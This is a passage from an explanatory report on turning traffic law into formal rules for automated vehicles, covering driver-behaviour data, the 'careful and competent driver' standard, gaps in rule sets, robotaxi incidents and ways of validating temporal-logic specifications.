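Gupta and colleagues combine the two sources in the opposite order. In their system, Janaka, a language model proposes formulas from the designer's explanation and the traces. If none fits the traces well enough, a solver takes them apart and builds a better formula from the pieces. In 12 of 17 case studies, the result was better than the language model's own formula.

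One example in the paper is an app whose users should stay logged in until they log out or their session expires. The language model wrote "eventually" where the designer had said "always". The repaired formula restores "always", but it requires that at every moment after a login, the user is using the app, the session is expiring or the user is logging out. A user who logs out and then stops using the app therefore violates it. The log excerpt in the paper can't reveal this problem, because it shows the user still using the app at every moment, even while logging out.

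## Whether what people do shows what the law requires

Recordings of drivers can supply a number for a rule whose structure comes from the law, as in Yu and co-workers' study of lane changes. But what drivers do can differ widely from what the rule requires.

### Habits, norms and duties

A regularity is something most people do. A social norm is something people also expect of each other, and they disapprove of anyone who doesn't do it. A legal duty exists because a legislature or court imposed it, and it binds drivers even if most of them ignore it and nobody minds. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made much the same distinction in 1961 between a group's habits and its rules.

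A trace of positions and speeds shows only what drivers regularly do. Horns and flashing headlights would be some evidence of a norm, if the recording included them, but someone has to read the law to find out what it requires.

Speeding on motorways is a regularity. In 2023, roadside counters in Great Britain recorded about 45% of cars above the motorway limit in free-flowing traffic, and the share in the German recordings was 22%. Speeding is sometimes close to a norm as well, since a driver who keeps to the limit in the overtaking lane may soon have another car right behind. None of this changes drivers' legal duty, because the law already sets the limit. A program that inferred a limit of 78 mph from British traffic would be wrong about the law, even though it described the traffic correctly.

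Rolling stops are also common. At the two German junctions, at least a fifth of the drivers who faced a stop sign probably broke the rule. But there is hardly a norm in favour of rolling through, since few people would blame a driver for stopping. In early 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in the United States because their driver-assistance software could let them roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph when it detected nobody nearby. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, did not accept the feature, even though many human drivers do the same.

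Of these three duties, only following distance is vague enough for recordings to help settle what it requires. The statute requires only a "sufficient" distance. By the formula that Maierhofer and colleagues used, 37% of vehicles were too close at some point, but perhaps some of those drivers complied and the formula was too strict.

### From a competent driver to a number

When a legal term is vague, courts ask what a reasonable or competent driver would have done. The argument for using recordings is that skilled drivers are competent, so their recorded behaviour shows where the legal threshold lies.

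British law uses such a standard. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes "careful and competent" as the legal benchmark for assessing human drivers. A driver is careless if their driving falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver.

However, "expected" can mean either "demanded" or "predicted". A teacher can demand that pupils do their homework while predicting that half of them won't. The legal standard uses "expected" to mean "demanded", whereas recordings support predictions about what people will do.

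In 1932, a US appeals court had to decide whether tug owners had taken reasonable care by following common practice. Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm. Radio forecasts would have warned the crews, but the tugs had no working receivers, and few tug owners supplied them. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but he held the owners liable because some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Recordings of skilled drivers can therefore be evidence of what the law requires, but a court may still decide that all of those drivers were following other cars too closely.

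### Whose driving counts

The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Great Britain, considered three possible standards for automated vehicles. A vehicle could be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. The government has proposed the first. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport's consultation, explains that this standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted, and people who can drive well but don't always take care.

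On this view, a drone recording of everyone on a motorway samples the wrong drivers. For its work on automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, defines a careful and competent driver as one proficient enough to be admitted to the training programme for driving examiners. British officials have adapted the framework that examiners use in driving tests, and members of the public at government workshops suggested using the advanced driving exam.

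These definitions identify people whom researchers could record, but they select mainly for skill. A driver with excellent car control may follow other cars closely because she trusts her reactions. A qualification does not guarantee knowledge of the law either, as the Queensland instructors showed.

The British draft addresses part of this problem. Under its tenth principle, data from human drivers should be sufficiently representative of those who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". This works well when the rule used to select drivers sets a numerical limit. For example, an engineer can discard data from everyone who was speeding and study how early the others brake for a bend. The approach is circular for following distance, because the engineer has to know what distance is sufficient before she can tell which drivers kept it.

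She could try to escape the circle by selecting drivers who obey some other rule, such as the speed limit, and assuming that they are careful in general. The German motorway figures are a warning against this. If the breach rates that Maierhofer and colleagues found for the separate rules are added up, they come to 65.3% of vehicles, while 63.4% broke at least one rule. The totals are so close that hardly any vehicle broke two. At most 1.8% can have both exceeded the speed limit and followed too closely, which gives these shares:

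| Vehicles | Share that followed too closely |
|---|---|
| Broke the speed limit | at most 8% |
| Kept the speed limit | at least 45% |

Selecting law-abiding drivers by their speed would therefore have produced a sample with far more tailgating. The likely reason is dense traffic, which makes it hard to speed and easy to follow too closely. Lorries may also explain some of the pattern, because they have a lower speed limit. Selecting drivers by their record over several years would probably work better than using a few seconds of motorway driving.

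### What the choice of percentile decides

Even with the right drivers, someone has to turn a range of behaviour into one number. Suppose researchers record 1,000 ordinary drivers and 1,000 driving examiners, each following another car at 108 km/h. The 5th percentile is the time gap that 5% of the drivers fall below, and the 50th is the median. All the time gaps in this table are invented:

| Threshold set at | Ordinary drivers | Examiners |
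|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.7 s (21 m) | 1.5 s (45 m) |
| 50th percentile | 1.7 s (51 m) | 2.1 s (63 m) |

The same recordings of ordinary drivers can thus yield a minimum of 21 m or 51 m. They also can't show how many of those drivers break the law, because that share depends on the percentile chosen as the threshold. If it is the 5th percentile, 5% of them are in breach, and if it is the median, half are.

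A threshold set at a low percentile of a careful group is easier to defend than the alternatives. Competence is a minimum standard, so the median would be an odd threshold because half of all competent drivers would fail to meet it. No percentile of ordinary drivers can be justified in a similar way unless someone already knows what share of them drive carefully enough.

The result also needs checking against physics. With equal braking and a one-second reaction, the safe-distance formula requires 30 m, so a 21 m rule would permit collisions no matter how many people drive that way. The Department for Transport's summary of responses to an earlier call for evidence includes a suggestion that automated vehicles should respond in less than 1.6 seconds. The suggestion describes this as the perception and response time that courts consider reasonable for a human driver. At 108 km/h, a vehicle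 travels 48 m in that time, slightly more than the examiners' 5th percentile in the table.

Setting the minimum gap again from new recordings every few years would also be a problem, because once many cars on the road are programmed to keep the old minimum, the recordings will partly reflect that threshold.

### The careful and competent driver in British law

The Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024. Besides the comparison with careful and competent drivers, its statement of safety principles aims for authorised vehicles to make British roads safer. The government published a draft on 17 June 2026, and the consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The transport secretary would use the principles to decide whether to authorise a vehicle and to assess the whole fleet's performance each year.

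The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, not higher. Its ten principles describe behaviour: for example, a vehicle should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, respond to hazards proactively, and adapt to road and weather conditions while keeping safe margins, though none specifies how large a safe margin is.

The Department for Transport considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and decided against it. Early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results, crash figures only become available after the vehicle is on the road, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions reliably. These are sound objections to a crash target, but they don't apply to a minimum following distance, which engineers can measure on a test track.

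The department expects vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers to make the roads safer. It cites research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, as evidence that automated vehicles can outperform average drivers. Waymo reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. The department acknowledges that this is one company's record in another country. The crash figure is also little help in deciding which human behaviours a vehicle should copy.

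The earlier call for evidence drew 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. Most of those who described careful and competent driving listed behaviours such as smooth control and anticipating hazards. A few thought nobody could define it, and pointed out that case law contains no absolute standard for careless or dangerous driving. Others thought the standard was too low for machines that never get tired. Both complaints may be right, since a standard can be vague and still be lower than what a machine could achieve.

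### The international rules

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations body adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The two instruments are UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Both apply to vehicles that perform the whole driving task at least some of the time.

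Neither became binding on that day. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries in the relevant treaty six months to object to Regulation 185. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them object, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027. The Global Technical Regulation depends on national action. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each signatory should begin the process of putting some or all of it into national law, but may report that it can't.

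Under the general standard, which is again a human one, the system should perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". In its comments on the draft, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents US carmakers and their suppliers, objects that this doesn't define the human baseline or explain how to show that a vehicle meets it. US vehicle safety standards must be objective because manufacturers certify their own vehicles against them. The Alliance would prefer measurable criteria for particular scenarios. Its members have an interest in avoiding open-ended duties, but some of the British respondents, who were mostly not manufacturers, made the same complaint.

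Britain proposed an explanatory note in May 2026 under which manufacturers would have to explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would achieve (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). They could do so by modelling a reference driver or by describing behaviours. The approval authority could then see each manufacturer's choice, but one company could still choose driving examiners as its reference while another chose a group with lower driving standards.

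### A driver made of four numbers

An older rule shows what a reference driver looks like. UN Regulation 157, which countries adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping on motorways, includes a model of a skilled human driver. For a car cutting in from the next lane, the model has these parameters:

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| The other car counts as cutting in | once it is 0.375 m from the centre of its lane |
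| The driver assesses the risk | 0.4 s |
| The driver starts to brake | 0.75 s later |
| Braking builds up to its full force | 0.6 s, reaching 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) |

The regulation attributes the first three values mainly to Japanese research and data, and the braking figures to experiments by NHTSA and Japan. An engineer simulates how this driver would respond to a cut-in. The automated system has to avoid any collision that the simulated driver avoids. If the simulated driver crashes, the regulation treats the collision as one that a skilled person could not have prevented.

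This solves the measurement problem the Alliance complains about, and anyone can repeat the calculation. But the model covers only a few emergencies. It starts when the other car is already moving over, so it can't show whether a careful driver would have noticed the slow lorry ahead of that car and left more room. A vehicle could match the simulated driver in every cut-in and still follow too closely at other times. The values also come from particular places, and the British draft would require comparisons with human drivers to use data representative of drivers in Great Britain.

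### Fitting a safety formula to traffic

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formal rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, published in 2017. Its rule for following distance resembles the German formula but makes more cautious assumptions. The rear car may accelerate during its response time ρ at a rate *a*, and then brakes at only *b_r*, while the front car brakes at *b_f*:

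safe gap = v_r·ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

Suppose both cars travel at 108 km/h, with a response time of one second, acceleration of 2 m/s² and the front car braking at 8 m/s². The safe gap is 60 m if the rear car brakes at 6 m/s², 103 m at 4 m/s² and 145 m at 3 m/s². The formula's usefulness therefore depends on its parameter values, and researchers have used recordings of driving to set them. Naumann, Wirth and colleagues analysed the parameters on German motorways in *On Responsibility Sensitive Safety in Car-following Situations* (2021). Xu, Wang and colleagues calibrated them the same year on naturalistic driving data, which are recordings of people's everyday trips.

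Calibrating the formula to how hard people brake can give the opposite result from calibrating it to how much room they leave. Drivers on an ordinary trip rarely brake as hard as they could. If 3 m/s² is typical of the recordings, the formula gives a minimum gap of 145 m, which almost nobody leaves on a busy motorway.

Matching the gaps has the reverse problem. Suppose a driver follows 0.7 seconds behind another car. If we ignore acceleration and assume that both cars brake equally hard, the gap is safe under the formula only if her response time is at most 0.7 seconds. Fitting the formula to her driving will therefore give a response time of 0.7 seconds, although nobody has measured how quickly she reacts. This value only restates the gap, but an engineer might mistake it for evidence that the gap is safe. Response times and braking limits should come from separate experiments, as the Regulation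 157 values mostly do.

### Asking people which drive is better

Researchers can also ask people to judge driving instead of recording how they drive. Helou, Dusi and colleagues did this in *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), a study from the self-driving company Motional. They prepared 92 traffic scenarios, each with several ways of driving through it, then showed annotators pairs of these drives and asked which they preferred. Separately, a program scored how badly each drive violated 14 expert-designed rules.

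The team then tried to predict the preferences from the scores. It compared statistical models trained on the annotators' answers with a rulebook it had written by hand without using those answers. The 14 scores were enough to predict most of the choices, and the rulebook was easier to understand than the models and only modestly less accurate. The answers also gave the team ideas for changing the rulebook and adding new rules.

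Annotators' preferences between drives are better evidence of a social norm than recordings of how people drive, because someone who speeds may still disapprove of speeding. But a preference for one drive over another does not show that either was legal. If most annotators preferred a car that rolled slowly through an empty junction, the law would still require it to stop.

### When traffic ignores the text

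The tolerance that police allow above a speed limit doesn't change the limit, and a court can still rely on the limit after a crash. Common behaviour can eventually change the law if an authority acts on it. Traffic engineers in the United States have often set speed limits near the 85th percentile, the speed that 85% of drivers in free-flowing traffic don't exceed, but driving at that speed becomes legal only once the authority has changed the limit.

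The British and international rules both require automated vehicles to obey traffic law. There is good reason to be stricter with a manufacturer than with a driver who drifts over the speed limit going downhill, because the manufacturer decides in advance and for every car in the fleet. Maierhofer and colleagues add that obeying the rules need not disturb traffic, since automated vehicles react faster than people. That is true of following distance if the law allows a shorter gap for vehicles that react faster. Faster reactions don't help if the minimum gap is a fixed two seconds, or if everyone else on the road is speeding.

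The opposite case starts from safety. One respondent to the British call for evidence warned that people may drive more aggressively around an automated vehicle that seems too cautious. The Alliance objects that US traffic laws differ between states and cities and often require judgement, so they cannot serve as an objective federal standard. It also considers separate software for each jurisdiction impractical. This last objection is weak, because human drivers must follow local rules as soon as they cross a state line, and a car can store those rules with its map.

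Obeying traffic law often causes less delay or obstruction than it seems. Suppose a car at 108 km/h keeps a legal gap, another driver cuts into it once a minute, and each time the car falls back 30 m to restore the gap. After an hour it has lost 1.8 km, or one minute of driving. A full stop at an empty junction takes a few seconds. British motorways carry lorries with limiters set to 56 mph, so a car doing 70 in the left lane is not an unusual obstacle.

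Merging is harder. A car that joins at 70 mph when the traffic is doing 80 needs a larger gap than a car that matches the traffic's speed, and on a busy road it may wait a long time for that gap. If a regulator concludes that matching speed is safer, it can write an exception for merging, with a maximum speed and a time limit. Engineers could then add the exception to the formula, and the police would know that the car was allowed to exceed the speed limit while merging.

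## Situations the derived rules do not cover

A gap is a situation in which the derived rules give no answer, or give one that their writers never considered. A car that speeds up to merge is not an example, because it breaks a written rule.

### Four kinds of gap

Sometimes the regulations have no provision for a situation. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026), state law allowed police to issue such tickets only to a licensed person. The gap was in the enforcement rules, so even a perfect translation of the vehicle code would have reproduced it, and only lawmakers could close it.

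More often a provision exists but nobody has encoded it. The German junction formulas leave out cyclists, so a monitor that used only those formulas would pass a car that cut off a cyclist. Engineers can find most of these gaps by marking every provision in the statute that has no formula. Filling them is harder, because some provisions are difficult to encode. Sogokon and colleagues consider it impossible at present to formalise requirements that refer to what a pilot of a certain skill could do.

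A formula can also lack a predicate for the fact that decides the case. Suppose a police officer at a junction raises a hand to stop a car that has a green light. The officer's signal overrides the light, and the encoder may well know this. But if the trace records only positions, speeds and lights, a car that the officer waves through and a car that ignores the officer produce the same trace. No formula can distinguish the two cars until someone adds a detector for hand signals.

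Finally, the law may rely on something every driver knows but no text states. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because its cars were entering flooded streets. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) adds that the company recalled more than 3,000 vehicles over software that had led some of them into standing water. A general duty to drive with care arguably covers floods, but a traffic code may not mention water of unknown depth, which leaves no specific rule to encode.

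### Why a missing rule is hard to notice

A rule that is too strict soon attracts attention, as it did for Esterle and colleagues, because the monitor flags nearly everyone. A missing rule produces no output at all. Take an invented example, in which a car drives between the cones into a closed freeway lane at 60 mph:

| Rule | Monitor's result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stay below 65 mph | satisfied | the margin is 5 mph |
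| Keep a safe distance | satisfied | the closed lane has no vehicle ahead |
| Stay within a lane | satisfied | the map still shows the lane |
| Keep out of closed lanes | none | nobody wrote the rule |

The report for this drive shows full compliance. The car even does better on following distance than the cars in the open lanes.

Adding the fourth rule isn't enough if the car fails to recognise the closure, because the monitor counts an if-then rule as kept whenever its condition is false. A simple precaution is to record how often each rule's condition was true. If a fleet passes road works every day and the condition "lane is closed" has been false for a month, something is wrong with the predicate. This check can't reveal a rule that nobody wrote, and neither can a proof, which covers only the formulas it is given.

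### Counting what the rules cover

To look for missing rules systematically, engineers need a list of situations that doesn't come from the rules. A scenario taxonomy, an organised list of the features a traffic situation can have, provides one. Jian and colleagues matched laws to scenarios using a taxonomy that combines three international standards. Its 227 tags cover roads, infrastructure, traffic management (including temporary controls), the environment, road users and digital messages. The simplest measure of coverage is the share of tags that appear in at least one rule.

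Duties often depend on several features at once, so combinations of tags are a better test. The 227 tags form 25,651 pairs, many of them impossible, and far more combinations of three or more. Counting only the combinations that occur in recordings is more practical. The 104,608 segments in Jian and colleagues' recordings contain 896 combinations, which is few enough for a lawyer to review.

The measured coverage depends on whether the engineers count combinations or segments. Suppose the rules give an answer for 806 of the 896 combinations, which is 90%. If each of the other 90 occurred in just one segment, the rules would cover 99.9% of the segments. A company could truthfully publish either figure. The lower one is more useful for finding gaps, because recordings are least likely to show what the system should do in rare situations.

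Both figures can also be too high. A combination counts as covered once any rule applies to it, even if the rule that matters is missing. Jian and colleagues warn that a language model given a work zone may retrieve general speed limits instead of the duties for work zones. Such a scene would still count as covered. Also, under a taxonomy without a tag for flooding, a flooded street and a dry one would count as the same situation.

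### When stopping is the wrong default

Because no list of situations is complete, engineers also specify what a vehicle should do when no rule applies. A common default is a minimal-risk stop, in which the vehicle halts in the safest place it can reach. This works well for a warehouse robot, but on a public road the stop may break the law, since traffic codes forbid stopping in many places, including junctions and pedestrian crossings.

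Waymo's cars received 4,178 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). Most probably came from ordinary pick-ups and waiting, but they show how often a car stopped in a city breaks a rule.

US truck drivers who stop on the shoulder of a motorway must normally place warning devices on the road. A driverless truck can't do this, so without an exemption it would soon be in breach, even if stopping there was its safest default. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that the federal regulator has granted an exemption for driverless trucks to use beacons mounted on the cab instead.

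A stop can also cause a crash. Suppose a car halts in a motorway lane just past a bend, where drivers behind cannot see it until they are 70 m away. At 108 km/h, with a one-second reaction time and braking at 8 m/s², a driver needs 86 m to stop, so she would hit the car at about 58 km/h. Slowing down and continuing to the next exit might be much safer, provided the car can still detect the road ahead. The default therefore needs its own rules about where to stop and when to keep moving.

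### Asking a person

The other common defence is to hand the decision to a human. In 2020 Fisher and colleagues described this as the expected arrangement for self-driving cars, with responsibility passing to the human if the car fails dangerously, faces a safety dilemma or meets a situation outside its scope. For a driverless taxi, the nearest qualified person is a remote operator, who may be responsible for many cars.

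A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed the weakness of this arrangement. CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* recounts that Waymo vehicles stalled and blocked intersections. According to Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026), they were waiting for remote staff to confirm what to do at the dead traffic lights. California law covers this situation by requiring drivers to treat a dead signal as a stop sign. If Speedway Media's account is right, the cars stalled because they could not apply that rule with enough confidence to proceed without help, and too many of them needed help at once.

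In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each car requests help once every ten hours, and each request takes an operator 30 seconds. The fleet then generates 100 requests an hour, or 50 minutes of work, which two operators can handle easily. If a power cut makes every car request help at the same moment, 20 operators need 25 minutes to answer them all. A company that staffs for the average load will therefore have too few operators during events that affect a whole city.

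A bill in the California Senate would limit how many vehicles one operator may monitor. That would shorten the queue for an operator, but some decisions can't wait even when one is available. A car at 108 km/h travels 900 m in 30 seconds, so it still needs a safe default while it waits.

### Rules that change with time and place

A rule set without gaps will develop them as the law changes. For example, the *Final Statement of Reasons* for California's new driverless vehicle regulations records that the Department of Motor Vehicles published its proposal in April 2025, then modified the text in December and again in January 2026. The department adopted the regulations on 28 April, and police could use the new enforcement procedure from 1 July. An engineer who had encoded the first draft would have had to check the encoded rules against two later versions and make sure that the new rules took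 effect on the right day.

Each formula therefore needs a record of the provision it came from, the version of the text, the area where it applies and the dates between which it is valid. If a monitor checks a 30 June drive in August, it should use the rules that applied on 30 June. After an amendment, engineers can run the old and new formulas on stored traces and review every drive whose verdict has changed. If each of a code's 300 provisions changed as often as Queensland's section on solid lines, five times in about eight years, someone would have to review almost 190 amendments a year. That section may change unusually often, but the work would still be considerable at half the rate.

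Moving to another state can have the same effect as an amendment. California lets oncoming drivers pass a stopped school bus on any road with at least two lanes in each direction, whereas Texas lets them pass only if something physically separates the two directions. A car that followed the California rule on an undivided four-lane road in Texas would pass the bus illegally. Waymo operates in 15 metropolitan areas (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), so it has to manage many such differences. One solution is to attach the rules to the map, as Jian and colleagues did for nine regions in the United States and China where robotaxis operate.

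Temporary orders change faster than maps. California's regulations let local emergency officials send manufacturers a "do not enter" zone. Sierra Daily News explains that vehicles already inside must leave and others must stay out. Vehicles inside have two minutes to leave. Expressing this takes two formulas, one forbidding a car outside the zone to enter and one requiring a car inside to be out within two minutes. With only the second, a car could drive through the scene of a fire as long as it left within two minutes. The boundary and the times can be data, so nobody has to write new formulas for each fire.

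At road works, a crew may move the cones overnight without notifying anyone, and the car then has to recognise the closure from the cones themselves.

### School buses, road works and emergency crews

CBS News reports that Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after several passed school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms extended. Every US state prohibits this, so a missing law did not cause the problem. A recall of this kind updates the driving software, and the whole fleet can receive the update remotely.

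The road-works cases show that such a correction may not be enough. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo suspended its freeway rides and recalled all 3,871 vehicles in its fleet. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the recall filing gave two possible causes, that the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards or that they failed to recognise the construction zone. In formal rules, the first would be a mistaken priority and the second a false predicate.

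The cars returned to freeways in July with new software. In November, three of them entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to pass patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while a crew cleared debris, and several officers had to block it with their vehicles. A planner with no predicate for a police traffic break might have treated the patrol cars as slow traffic that it had room to pass, though this is only a guess.

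On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo says the encounters on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions. It has also suspended freeway service in other states.

Robotaxis have also obstructed emergency crews. Jacobs writes in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis* that officials in Austin reported a Waymo car had blocked an ambulance heading to a shooting. San Francisco's fire department has repeatedly complained about driverless cars entering emergency scenes.

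These cases show the possible consequences of missing or misapplied rules, but they don't establish that a formal derivation failed, because the developers have not published their specifications. An outsider can't tell whether a car had no rule about work zones, had a bad one, or had a good one but failed to detect the cones.

### California's notices of noncompliance

Since 1 July 2026, a Californian police officer who sees a driverless car commit an apparent traffic violation can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or gives it to a company representative at the scene. Otherwise the officer sends it to the company. The manufacturer must forward it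 to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marked it for priority review because the driving looked dangerous.

Mixon (2026), in *No box for robot*, points out that a notice is neither a fine nor a citation. It matters because the DMV controls the manufacturer's permit and can restrict where, when and in what weather a fleet drives, or suspend or revoke the permit. Phil Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety researcher quoted by Speedway Media, thinks a fine of several hundred dollars would matter little to a large technology company, whereas a record of violations lets the DMV act on patterns.

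The DMV does not appear to have published a count of notices yet. A low count would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the cars drive well or that officers find the form too much trouble. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, raised this concern about the draft. It wanted notices to be as easy to issue as ordinary tickets and the DMV to also receive violations caught by automated enforcement.

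Engineers can best use the notices to check their own monitors. If an officer reports a violation and the monitor found none on the same drive, either the officer was mistaken or the monitor has a missing rule, a wrong rule or a faulty predicate. The officer's report doesn't depend on the company's list of rules, so it can reveal a gap that the monitor would never flag. But officers can only report what they happen to see, and a car that drives into a flood may break no provision an officer could name.

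## Checking that a specification matches what was intended

A police officer's notice can reveal a rule that engineers forgot or got wrong, but only after a car has misbehaved on the road. Validation is meant to find such errors earlier, by checking that a specification expresses what its writers intended. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) cites the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's observation that almost all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, not from mistakes in implementing them.

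A proof cannot show that a specification matches what was intended, because a proof connects formal statements and the intent behind a rule isn't written in any logic. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues note that verification defines correctness only relative to the desired properties. Writing the intent down precisely enough to use in a proof would produce another formula, which somebody would also have to check. Every validation method therefore compares the formula with some other expression of the intent that can also be wrong, such as a second formula, an English sentence or a lawyer's verdict on a particular drive.

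### Whose intent counts

The intent behind a traffic rule could come from several sources. The legislators who voted for it may have had different reasons, and most of them never thought about autonomous cars. Australia's High Court looks for the meaning that the legislature is taken to have intended, which judges work out from the text, its context and its purpose, without asking any legislator. Other possible sources are any guidance a regulator has published on the rule and the intentions of the engineer who chose a ten-second limit.

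Courts have the final say on what a legal rule means, but engineers can't get a ruling in advance, so they have to predict it. Splitting the comparison in two helps, as the German researchers did by restating each rule in ordinary language before formalising it. Lawyers can then compare the restatement with the law, and engineers can compare the formula with the restatement. A formula that gives a driver ten seconds to make way may match its restatement even though a court would have allowed only five.

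A specification based on a company policy is easier to check because the engineer can ask the person who wrote the policy. A skilled demonstrator can also answer questions, but may not be able to state the rule she follows.

### One rule and five drives

Traffic codes generally require drivers to make way for emergency vehicles. An engineer might write:

always (approaching → eventually yield)

Here "approaching" means that an emergency vehicle with its siren on is behind the car and within 100 m, and "yield" means that the car has pulled aside. The formula sounds like the rule, but every recording without an emergency vehicle satisfies it. So does a drive in which the car blocks an ambulance for ten minutes before pulling aside. A monitor running in the car could never report a breach, because the car might still yield later. Adding a time bound fixes both the delay and the monitoring:

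always (approaching → eventually[0,10] yield)

The ten seconds are invented. This version still accepts a car that darts aside for one second in every ten, so a colleague might propose a formula that makes the car stay aside:

always (approaching throughout the last ten seconds → yield)

The table gives the verdict of each formula on five invented drives:

| Drive | Intended | Eventually | Within 10 s | From 10 s on |
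|---|---|---|---|---|
| No emergency vehicle comes | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| Car pulls aside after 5 s and waits for the ambulance to pass | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| Car pulls aside after ten minutes | broken | satisfied | broken | broken |
| Car pulls aside for one second in every ten, with the ambulance behind it for a minute | broken | satisfied | satisfied | broken |
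| Car never moves aside and the ambulance swerves round it after 8 s | broken | broken | broken | satisfied |

The third formula gets the fourth drive right but the fifth one wrong, because in the fifth the ambulance was never behind the car for a full ten seconds. Joining the second and third formulas with "and" gives the intended verdict on all five drives. The combined formula still accepts a car that pulls aside at second 9, after the ambulance has swerved past, but none of the five drives includes that case.

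### What a program can check alone

The check that takes the least effort is satisfiability, in which a solver determines whether any trace satisfies the formula. If none does, the formula contradicts itself. An empty road satisfies all three emergency-vehicle formulas, so this check finds none of their faults.

The same solver can test whether several rules are consistent with each other, but testing the rules alone misses many conflicts. The two Singapore instructions, to leave a metre beside a parked vehicle and not to cross a double white line, pass this test because a car can follow both on any road without a badly parked vehicle. To find the conflict, an engineer has to add the situation as a condition: a vehicle is parked beside the line, the lane is narrow, and the car has to get past. The emergency rule also has to be tested in a specific situation, with an ambulance behind the car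 and a solid line beside it. Someone therefore has to list the situations and run the check on each, and the check finds conflicts only in those situations.

Realisability is a stricter requirement than satisfiability. A formula is satisfiable if it can be met when everybody cooperates, and realisable if the car has a strategy that meets it whatever the others do. "Always stay at least 30 m behind the car ahead" is satisfiable but not realisable, because another driver can cut into the gap. The German motorway rule therefore allows three seconds to restore the distance, but even that may not be enough. If a car cuts in 5 m ahead at the same speed, opening the gap to 30 m within three seconds takes steady braking at 5.6 m/s², which could endanger the driver behind.

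For the emergency rule, suppose other traffic can box the car in for up to a minute. The car can still satisfy the first formula by waiting for a space, but no strategy can guarantee the second. The time bound that fixed the earlier fault causes this one, so the second formula needs an exception for when there is no room to pull aside.

A synthesis program can help with this check by trying to construct a strategy that satisfies the specification. It returns either a strategy or evidence that none exists. If it returns a strategy, engineers should still read it. For example, a car that parks on the verge and never leaves satisfies all three formulas, so the program might well return that strategy. Anyone who read it would see that the specification must also require the car to get somewhere.

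Engineers often make a rule realisable by assuming something about other drivers, for example that nobody cuts in closer than 10 m. If the assumption is false on most roads, the rule requires nothing most of the time. A formula is vacuously true on a trace that satisfies it only because the assumption is false.

A program can test for vacuity by replacing part of the formula with a condition that is never true. Replacing "yield" with "false", for example, gives a rule that a drive can satisfy only if no emergency vehicle approaches. A drive that satisfies this rule is therefore no evidence that the car would have yielded. The test picks out the first drive in the table, but not the one where the car waited ten minutes, because an ambulance did approach and the car eventually yielded.

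Vehicles that never met the stop sign satisfied Maierhofer and colleagues' stop rule vacuously, which inflated the 90% compliance rate. A car that runs the sign can also satisfy the rule vacuously. The rule applies only when a car passes the stop line, meaning that the line is less than 1 m ahead at one time step and no longer ahead at the next. At 50 km/h, a car recorded ten times a second moves about 1.4 m between steps, so it can go from 1.2 m before the line to 0.2 m beyond it. Read literally, the rule then never applies, and the monitor counts the driver as compliant. It would miss about 28% of drivers who ignored the sign at this speed. Recording 25 times a second would prevent this, because the car would then move less than 0.6 m per step.

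### Comparing independent versions

Two engineers can formalise the same restatement independently, and a program can then check whether their formulas are equivalent by searching, as Roy and Huang's learner does, for a drive on which the formulas disagree. If one engineer wrote "eventually" and the other "within ten seconds", the program might return a drive in which the car pulls aside after 11 seconds, and a lawyer can say whether that was too slow.

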